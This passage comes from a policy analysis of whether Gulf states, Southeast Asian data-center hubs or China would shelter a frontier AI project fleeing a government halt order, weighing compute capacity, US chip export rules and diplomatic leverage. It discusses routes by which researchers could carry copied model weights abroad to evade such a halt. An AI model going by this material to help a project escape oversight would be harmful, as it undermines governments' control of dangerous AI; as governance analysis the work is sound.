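Paying AI researchers to stay would cost far more than paying Russian scientists who earned $50 a month. As an invented example, suppose a halt put 1,000 frontier researchers out of work and their home state paid each of them $1 million a year to stay. That would cost $1 billion a year, or about $8 million for each researcher whose mind it changed, if the grants worked as well as they seem to have in Russia. This is a lot for a research program, but not for a government that believed it was preventing a catastrophe.

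Money might work less well on AI researchers, however. The Russians had lost their income, while an AI researcher whose project was halted might already be rich and mainly want to continue the work. Gröttrup's team had villas, bonuses and a tennis court, but was miserable without experiments. The science centers offered research as well as pay, and 61% of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey said Western money had encouraged more work with civilian uses. A home state could similarly fund whatever AI research the halt order still allowed.

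Even a very successful program would leave some people willing to go, as 12% of the Russian grant holders were. This matters less for rockets, because one engineer can't build a missile industry, but one AI researcher could carry a copy of a model's weights. Payments are therefore better suited to preventing a host from training new models than to preventing it from getting an existing one.

### What a model changes

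The weapons scientists mostly brought knowledge, and their hosts had to turn it into machines. In the Soviet Union this took a year, even with German parts, specialists and factory equipment. In Egypt the effort went on much longer and failed. A fleeing AI team could bring a finished model, which the host could start using as soon as it had the right chips and someone to set it up.

A model is still useless without compute, just as Egypt's rockets were of little use without a way to guide them. The Soviets overcame their dependence on German parts by learning to make their own within about a year of the first launch, but few hosts could do the same with advanced chips.

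An AI host would also have an advantage at first, because the home state would have far less time to act once the weights had been copied. Israel and West Germany could try violence, diplomacy and money during the four years between the Germans' move to Egypt and the departure of most of their leaders. The older cases are a better guide to what would happen later, when the project needed more chips, the staff wanted to go home and the host's own engineers had begun to wonder whether they still needed foreigners.

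## Would the Gulf monarchies take in a fleeing project?

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar could pay an AI team almost anything it asked, whereas Egypt lost some of its German rocket engineers because it ran short of foreign currency to pay them. But the three Gulf states rely on the United States for advanced chips and much of their defense, so defying an American halt order could harm them more than it would harm most hosts. Iranian attacks also damaged data centers in the Gulf during a recent war.

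### Why the rulers might want one

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building data centers largely to earn money from something other than oil and gas, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that Peng Xiao, the head of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, sees AI services as a possible Emirati export.

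All three states also want AI models of their own. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025, and Semafor noted that Abu Dhabi and Qatar had already made similar moves. A fleeing frontier project could bring any of them a far more capable model.

Electricity is cheap, at about 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour for data centers in Abu Dhabi and 11 in Dubai. These estimates come from an industry association's study, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes in *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). The Gulf also has plenty of land for large sites.

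Gulf funds could finance a laboratory, and they already own parts of several. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. Humain's 2025 agreement with xAI covered $3 billion in equity. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

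Very few people would need to agree to shelter a project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. When G42 and its American partners launched their Stargate UAE data center in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Tahnoun "a dear personal friend" (The National, 2025). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the Saudi sovereign fund that owns Humain. Rulers with this much control could accept a project, or hand it over, within days.

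### How much compute is running

The Gulf monarchies have announced far more data-center capacity than they have built. Al Bayan puts the operating capacity of all six at 1,055.5 MW, less than the 1,246 MW of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Much of the Gulf capacity is presumably used for ordinary cloud work and has no chips suited to frontier training.

| State | Running (MW) | Under construction (MW) | Largest plans |
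|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 476 | 417 | 5,000 MW campus, including the 1,000 MW Stargate UAE |
| Saudi Arabia | 467 | 486 | Humain: 1,900 MW by 2030 and 6,600 MW by 2034 |
| Qatar | Roughly 110 at most | 51 | A project by the investor Brookfield and the Qatari company Qai |

The Saudi running total is a ministry figure for early 2026, from IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026). The Qatari figure is the Gulf total minus the UAE and Saudi totals, so it also includes Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 New Data Center Projects Middle East 2026* lists the Brookfield project among the region's landmark developments.

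Stargate UAE was not yet running when Epoch AI updated its entry on November 23. Epoch AI expected the first 200 MW in December, with about 253,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a sixth of the compute at Colossus 2. But its latest satellite image was a year old, and a similar Emirati building had fallen more than a year behind schedule. According to Al Bayan, another 250 MW is planned each quarter after that, which would take the site past 1,000 MW in late 2027. Epoch AI estimates it will reach that level in January 2028.

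Saudi Arabia is further behind on large AI sites. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that builders had started on the first 100 MW of a 1,500 MW campus on the Red Sea. In October, Humain was still looking for a contractor for another 100 MW in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). A smaller expansion with Nvidia should arrive sooner. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that it will have about 27,000 chips, the first due by the end of 2026.

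Saudi Arabia's main difficulty is connecting sites to the grid. IT Business Net reports that transformers take two to four years to arrive. Saudi capacity grew by 27 MW in the first quarter of 2026, and at that pace the country would reach its 2030 target of 1,500 MW in about 2035. Large sites add capacity in big steps, so it could get there much earlier.

Other customers have already claimed much of the new capacity. Khazna, the largest Emirati operator, has committed all 360 MW it is building. In Saudi Arabia, 50 MW of Humain's Nvidia expansion is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first customer for Humain's Neom campus is Nebius, a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips), according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus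 at Neom* (2026). A ruler could give these customers' capacity to a fleeing project, but many of them are American and would complain to Washington.

### What Washington asked for in return

The UAE got access to American chips through an agreement that President Trump announced in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that the UAE promised to build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop chips from reaching other countries. According to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, the deal reportedly lets the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

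The UAE's ambassador in Washington says in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that Emirati organizations receiving the chips must accept regular audits, checks by outside firms and oversight by both governments. G42 is also testing a system that shows American partners, in real time, who is using the chips and for what. An American official quoted in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the system voluntary. If it works as described, a ruler who let a halted project use G42's machines could not expect to keep this secret for long.

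The first large export licences came in November 2025. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) that a one-gigawatt site needs about 500,000 chips, so each company's allotment would fill about 7% of one. The institute also urged the department to publish the requirements.

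In July 2026 the United States went much further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets the Emirati government, certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries, and two AI companies based in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. Other companies there still need licences. To keep their status, the two Emirati companies must become American ones by April 6, 2027, or apply again.

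The rule makes it easier for the UAE to build up a stock of chips, which would help a host whose supply might later be cut off. But it also puts more of those chips under the control of companies that must obey American orders. If either of the two Emirati companies became American, a halt order could bind it directly. The Commerce Department issued the rule without public comment and put it into effect the day it was announced, so a later government could presumably withdraw it just as fast.

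Saudi Arabia's published commitments are vaguer. In November 2025 it signed an AI partnership with the United States that makes use of Saudi land and energy, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Saudi Arabia raised its pledge to invest in the United States to almost $1 trillion the same week. The July rule covered neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar, so Washington could pressure them simply by refusing licences.

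The published terms of these agreements are mostly about keeping chips away from China and other rivals, and they do not mention halt orders. If a halted project continued on its territory, a Gulf government could argue that it had kept every promise, though Washington would be unlikely to accept this.

### How G42 gave up Chinese equipment

G42 has already had to choose between American technology and its links to China, which Washington wanted it to cut. It had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Biden administration limited the UAE's access to American chips because of the country's ties to China.

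In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The next month the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on the company. By February 2024 G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments as well.

Its reward came in stages. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The companies signed an agreement, worked out with both governments, that set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and the use of AI. Microsoft also got a seat on G42's board and is G42's biggest customer, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. But the licence for 35,000 chips came only in November 2025, almost two years after Xiao's announcement. In May 2026 the ambassador confirmed that the UAE had received its first batch of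 advanced chips.

The New Lines Institute, another Washington think tank, sees the episode as proof that the UAE will accommodate American security concerns. The episode is good evidence about the people who would decide whether to take in a fleeing project, because G42 belongs to the national security adviser's circle. They gave up what they had for chips they might not get for years, and they did so before Washington imposed any formal ban on the company. That timing fits Miller's finding that threats work best on dependent states that have not yet committed themselves.

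However, G42 gave up hardware that it could replace with something better, so obeying Washington brought the UAE closer to frontier AI. If a team arrived with the weights of one of the world's best models, obeying would mean giving up frontier AI. The G42 case therefore shows that Emirati leaders value American technology above Chinese technology, but not whether they would value American goodwill above a frontier model.

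### What the war did to the offer of safety

The Gulf states rely on American protection. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and keeps troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia signed a defense agreement with the United States in November 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia and US sign strategic defense agreement*, 2025). Qatar hosts Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East. After Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha in September 2025, President Trump signed an order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States.

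American bases also made the Gulf states targets. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbors that hosted American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not fully working. The report mentions no damage to data centers in Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

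In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra, which Iran attacked during the war.

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI building plans soon after the first Iranian attacks, and by September they were revising the design of the 5,000 MW campus. They will probably spread most of it across the country and protect it with air defenses. They may put some buildings underground, and those holding the most sensitive data inside mountains. Work on the first phase continues with some changes, and G42 said the whole project was on schedule. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for states that had long advertised themselves as safe havens.

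A fleeing project would have reason to worry that its host, by defying Washington, might lose the American help that protects the host's data centers from Iran. An obvious way for Washington to apply pressure would be to delay interceptors and spare parts, and a delay of a few weeks might frighten a ruler more than a formal sanction. The project would also be an attractive target for Iran even if it had broken with the American government.

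The planned underground sites and scattered buildings could help a host because they would be harder for anyone to destroy, including a home state that wanted to stop the work by force. But most of these sites do not exist yet, and their builders depend on American partners for the machines inside.

### Would Washington punish a useful partner?

A Gulf ruler might expect Washington to complain about a sheltered project but do little. The UAE has become valuable to the United States. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, cited the country's help in the war with Iran as a reason for the July rule. According to the Federal Register notice, Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion. An American president would hesitate to freeze that much money or give up bases during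 a conflict.

The Gulf states also have partners besides the United States. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and China's Alibaba opened its second Dubai data center in October 2025, more than a year after G42 had dropped its Chinese suppliers. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, two months before its agreement with Washington. Ambassador Al Otaiba has said of Emirati technology policy, "We are not hedging," but this is weak evidence, because he was speaking to Americans and an ambassador would say so whether or not it was true.

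The funds have a further motive because they own shares in American laboratories. If a halt order made a laboratory worthless, its Gulf investors might want to recover some of their money by letting the work continue in their own countries.

These points do lower the chance of severe punishment, but I think they are weaker than they look, because Washington has milder measures available.

Washington could slow chip approvals or arms deliveries without giving up a base or freezing any accounts. The Gulf monarchies' shares in American companies are also a poor reason to defy an American order, because the US government could block them from selling the shares or collecting any profit. Pakistan got away with its nuclear program while Washington needed its help, but that program did not rely on American factories and software.

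The Gulf monarchies could more easily defy a halt order that did not come from the United States. If China ordered a project to stop and its researchers fled to Abu Dhabi, the US government might be pleased to see them there. China could threaten trade, but the UAE would keep its chips and air defenses. A European order without US support would be even easier to defy.

### A whole company

A Gulf ruler would probably refuse a whole American company that arrived after a halt order. The region lacks the data center capacity to host it. Even if OpenAI gave up the entire first phase of Stargate UAE, a developer used to a site like Colossus 2 would have about a sixth of its former compute. The move would also be too public for Washington to ignore.

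Before any halt order, the same ruler might be eager to attract the company with money and a large new site. Saudi Arabia has the most room to grow and perhaps the greatest need for a famous tenant, but the UAE could open a site sooner. Either country might take in a smaller company fleeing a European order if Washington did not object.

### A few researchers with copied weights

A ruler could take in a small group much more easily, because there would be no need to announce it. The ruler would most likely keep the group briefly and then trade it to Washington.

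Each state has something to ask of the United States. The UAE might want lasting approval for its two AI companies, whose status is uncertain after April 2027. Saudi Arabia agreed to buy F-35 fighter jets in 2025, but the sale needed approval from Congress. A ruler could win concessions without making threats, by handing the group over as a favor and raising his other requests a few weeks later.

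Qatar might be the Gulf monarchy most willing to take in the project's staff, but it might also be the least able to give them chips. For years it has hosted leaders of Hamas, whom Israel and the United States consider terrorists. But Qatari officials say they opened the Hamas office at Washington's request, to allow negotiations. The arrangement is therefore a better precedent for holding fugitives while governments bargain over them than for protecting them from the United States.

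Longer shelter is more plausible if the halt order looks temporary. A ruler who expected an American court or the next president to cancel it might let the researchers stay and say that his lawyers were studying the matter. Keeping them away from large computers in the meantime would reduce the risk, but they could then do little of their work.

### A foreign branch

If the project already had a branch in the country, the ruler would have to decide whether to switch off machines that were already running. At Stargate UAE, G42 would have to choose whether to continue without OpenAI. The G42 case and the American monitoring suggest that the company would stop training new models. In Saudi Arabia, the draft law on data embassies might even put a branch under American law.

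The ruler would want compensation. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion at full size. Spread evenly over five years, that cost comes to about $630 million for each month the site stands idle. Washington could avoid paying most of this by letting G42 use the chips for work that the order allowed.

An order to stop running a finished model would be harder to accept. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the completed site could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. OpenAI's new agreements in Abu Dhabi already cover energy and public services. By 2028 a halt order might therefore interrupt the work of ministries and oil companies, which would give Emirati leaders a much better reason to refuse than protecting a group of foreign researchers would.

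If a Gulf monarchy sheltered a project, it would most likely obey the ban on training but quietly keep the existing model running while asking Washington for an exemption. This would need no new chips at first, and the ruler could describe it as keeping public services open. Washington might tolerate this for a while if US officials feared new training runs more than the models already in use.

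## Would Southeast Asia's data-center hubs take one in?

Southeast Asia's data-center hubs make their money from tenants, and some of the biggest have been Chinese companies renting advanced American chips that they could not buy. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia allowed these rentals while they were legal, though security officials in Washington worried about them. In November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for most such rentals. None of the four governments has faced a halt order, so their reactions to the new rule are probably the best evidence of how they would treat a tenant that Washington wanted to shut down.

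### Who owns the data centers and who rents them

Singapore had more than 1,400 MW of data-center capacity in 2024, according to its government, about three times what the UAE runs today. Most of Singapore's capacity presumably serves banks, websites and ordinary cloud customers. Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and electricity, and many developers went instead to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait.

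Malaysia had approved 117 data-center projects by November 2026, and 55 of them were operating (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). The boom was still growing in 2026, when Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) for data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

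Malaysia's data centers have both foreign and local owners. Google has a $15 billion project in the country, the Malaysian company YTL has a data center in Johor, and in October a Singapore neocloud called Megaspeed was building a large site there. Megaspeed also has subsidiaries in Thailand and Indonesia, which are smaller markets.

These governments want investment, jobs and a place in the American technology supply chain. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said Malaysia has no other choice if it wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. A country that hosts a data center doesn't normally get to use its tenant's model, so the strategic value of a sheltered project, S in the earlier inequality, is probably lower here than in the Gulf.

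### Chips that a Chinese company could rent but not buy

American exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023 they have also needed one to sell to a company elsewhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese, such as Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. But a Singaporean or Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the chips and rent out access to them over the internet. Until November 2026, such companies could legally supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

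Even the rule on buying became unclear for a while. The legal commentary *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) traces the confusion to May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. That system had absorbed part of the 2023 requirement, and some companies wondered whether the requirement had lapsed too.

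The Bureau of Industry and Security settled the question on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the buyer operated. The guidance did not ban renting, and genuine data-center operators could keep using the chips they had.

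This business was somewhat like a compute haven, because it gave Chinese companies computing power that many people in Washington wanted to deny them. But China had not ordered the companies to stop, and the United States had not yet banned the rentals, so the host governments were not defying anyone.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed became the best-known company in the trade. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

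Some of Megaspeed's business was more ordinary. The New York Times reported that its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in YTL's Johor data center. The landlord was Malaysian, the operator Singaporean-owned and the user Chinese. A government that wanted to stop a project in such a building could press any of the three, and might need only one to cooperate.

American investigators opened their case in 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the company's chief executive. The United States did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026. A halted project could not count on such a slow response, but the case suggests that a chip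 supplier may cut off a customer long before a government blacklists it.

Megaspeed probably accounts for only some of the restricted chips reaching China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached the country. That is more than the power capacity of Colossus 2.

### The November 16 rule

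On November 16, 2026, the bureau released an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50) that treats large-scale renting much like buying. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned four days before the release over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, which presumably added to the urgency. The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

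Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Significant means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

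Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,832. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 200 of the newer GB300s, which would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Colossus 2 has roughly 1,900 times the threshold, so a small Chinese customer can still rent without a licence but a frontier developer can't. Sites networked into a single system count as one.

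The rule also covers chips after delivery. If an owner bought chips for permitted customers and later reassigns them to Chinese customers above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even when the customer has no link to China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule describes these countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must file monthly reports. Garekar expects this to create two tiers in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft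 and Google.

The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, add licence requirements or put organizations on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist.

The rule does not mention halt orders, but Washington could adapt it to enforce one. It could add halted projects to the customers who need a licence, and keep the threshold and the threat to host states. Such a threat would be made in advance and backed by law, the kind Miller found most effective against nuclear programs. Washington would have to drop the 90 days, since a project could do a lot of training in that time. A ban on future chips would also leave the installed ones running.

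The rule leaves a gap in controls on model weights because it formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, which included an export-control category for them. To stop copied weights from going abroad, Washington would have to use other powers, perhaps like those it used against Anthropic in June.

### How the four governments replied

Singapore's ministries replied within hours that they were studying the rule and exploring "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean companies. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. But its home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help its investigations into server sales, despite repeated requests.

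Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-center operators on November 18 to comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licences and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington officially told it the requirements.

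Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to become a hub for sending American chips to China. Thai officials would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia was more reserved, saying it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect them. But earlier in the year its officials had raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, perhaps the most forceful step taken by any of the four countries. Ang reports that the officials found unused server racks with the chips missing.

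A closer test came on November 24, when news broke that the United States had put six Megaspeed affiliates and Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List. Alibaba says it will fight the listing and that Apex never diverted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The listing requires exporters to get a licence before transferring AI chips and other controlled technology to these seven companies. Malaysia's response was broader, as its investment agency would advise every data-center operator in the country not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This is the clearest example of a Southeast Asian government helping Washington shut out particular tenants. However, the advice was not an order, and few governments would have wanted to defend Megaspeed, which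 had become an embarrassment by then.

A week later, on December 1, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. But it would not agree to terms that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about making chips, not renting them, so this limit would not directly protect a Chinese tenant. It does suggest that Malaysia would resist an American demand that seemed aimed at Chinese business in general.

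### What Malaysia had already promised

Malaysia began controlling the chips before the United States changed its rule. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. Exporters also had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The permit requirement helps Washington keep chips out of China, but it would not affect a sheltered project, which would want to keep its chips in Malaysia.

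Malaysia went further in the trade agreement that Anwar and President Trump signed in October 2025, promising to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. If Washington enforced a halt order through export controls, it could argue that Malaysia had already agreed to help. But Anwar's speech in December suggests that the two governments are still negotiating how much Malaysia must do, so the promise may be less firm than it looks.

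### Data centers looking for new tenants

The November rule has left some owners with capacity meant for Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia has reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four countries, and banks have paused related loans.

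Nvidia had already been trying to reduce its customers' dependence on China. Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 7, in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, that the company had told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Morales (2026) reported, in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, that after the new US rule came out, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

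American companies are the obvious replacements because they don't need the new licences. The Business Times reports that the curbs are shifting Malaysia's data centers towards large American companies. That shift would make an American halt order easier to enforce there.

Trump's threat to tax American companies that build data centers abroad could slow this shift. A Malaysian developer might have Chinese customers who need a licence and American customers who face a tax. It is unclear whether the tax would apply to companies that only rent space.

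Empty data centers could make a fleeing project more attractive to host, though their owners might want it more than their governments would. The most useful sites would be those where chips are already running for Chinese customers who have to leave by February 17. A half-finished building whose servers never arrived would offer little more than space and electricity. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas, which would keep some of these chips in use if Washington licensed the work or it stayed below the threshold.

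### Would they defend a project that Washington had banned?

Southeast Asia's data-center hubs probably would not shelter a fleeing project, because the rent would be small compared with what they could lose. Suppose a project rented 100,000 H100s in Malaysia for a year at $2 per chip per hour, or about $1.75 billion in total. If losing access to American chips cost Malaysia $10 billion, the rent alone would justify sheltering the project only if Malaysia put the chance of punishment below 17.5%. In reality, much of the rent would go to the chips' owners rather than the country, and an industry that has attracted nearly $100 billion could lose far more than $10 billion.

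All four governments also moved towards compliance within about a week of the rule, before Washington had punished any of them. They may only have been polite in public, and it is too early to tell how strictly they will enforce compliance. But a government that planned to resist would be unlikely to start by telling its data centers to comply.

Singapore is the least likely of the four to shelter a project openly. It has good investigators and a reputation to protect, and its ministries have said that they won't condone companies using Singapore to get around foreign export controls. It might still insist on following its own legal procedures, especially if the United States asked for help without sharing evidence. A project might gain some weeks while officials examined the request. Singapore would be unlikely to delay much longer if Washington made clear that it feared a catastrophe.

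Malaysia has more reason to hesitate before turning such a project away. It has a large data-center building program, lenders who have become nervous, and a prime minister who wants to be seen standing up for foreign investors. A group with copied weights might rent data-center space in Johor before the government knew much about it. Once Washington named the group, Malaysia would probably do as it did with Megaspeed and advise operators to shut the group out. The main doubt is whether it would follow with a binding order quickly enough.

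Malaysia might resist pressure for longer if the project ran on Chinese-owned machines with Chinese-made chips. Washington would have less control over the supply of that hardware, and Anwar could present the dispute as a defense of Malaysia's right to trade with everyone. The project would then depend more on Beijing than on Kuala Lumpur.

Thailand has less to gain and would probably comply quickly, judging by its vice minister's reply. Indonesia might take longer to announce a position, but the raid on Megaspeed's subsidiary suggests that its officials will act on a specific American request. A fleeing team would find little in either country that it couldn't find in Johor.

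### A halt order from Beijing

These governments might treat a Chinese halt order differently. China is a leading trading partner of all four but does not supply the American chips in their data centers. China could hurt their exports and withdraw its investors, but the United States could help replace some of the lost business.

Beijing might not need the host governments' help. If Alibaba were training a model in Johor, China could order the parent company to stop, and Malaysia could stay out of it. Anwar would probably prefer this. He told parliament that if China imposed conditions like the American ones, they would be a matter for the companies, not the government. Singapore was similarly passive while China undid Meta's purchase of Manus.

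A host government would find it harder to stay out if Chinese researchers defied both Beijing and their employer and kept a model running on rented machines. China would then have to ask it to close the project or hand over the staff. The United States might want the researchers for itself, or at least want to keep China from getting them. Washington would also have some control over their compute, because a project above the threshold might need an American licence if it still had a Chinese parent.

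With Washington's support, Singapore or Malaysia might refuse to send the researchers back. But neither would want to keep the project for long, and either would probably be relieved if the team moved to the United States. If Washington agreed with Beijing that the work should stop, I see little reason for any of the four to protect it.

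## Would China or another rival power take one in?

China could refuse an American halt order with less to fear than Southeast Asia's governments, which depend on Washington for chips. Among the states that compete with the United States for military and economic influence, only China has enough compute to matter to a frontier project.

Washington has fewer ways to punish China than Malaysia or the UAE. It already refuses to sell China its best AI chips, and it has no defense commitment to China that it could withdraw. It could raise tariffs, but China can retaliate. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in products from cars to missiles, and the Trump administration then agreed to a trade truce. The administration has since been careful not to upset the truce. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that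 Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

China could still jeopardize its trade talks with the United States by sheltering a fleeing AI project. The two governments have proposed cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and Trump and Xi Jinping may decide on the cuts and the future of the trade truce in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

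China might also learn more from a fleeing project than any other host would. It has thousands of AI engineers who could study the project's methods and use them elsewhere, much as Soviet engineers learned from the Germans who had built the V-2. A Gulf monarchy could run a finished model but would probably need the project's staff to build the next one. But China already has good models of its own, so a project that was only slightly better would be worth less to Beijing than to a state with nothing similar.

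### Could Chinese data centers carry the project?

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of its cooling equipment and estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out what is inside. They think it runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equal to roughly 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimate that Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute, so a training run that took a month there would take about 14 months at Horinger, even if the project had the whole site to itself. Epoch AI's data center database has a higher figure for Colossus 2, which would lengthen the run at Horinger to about 18 months.

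Huawei's Horinger site is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

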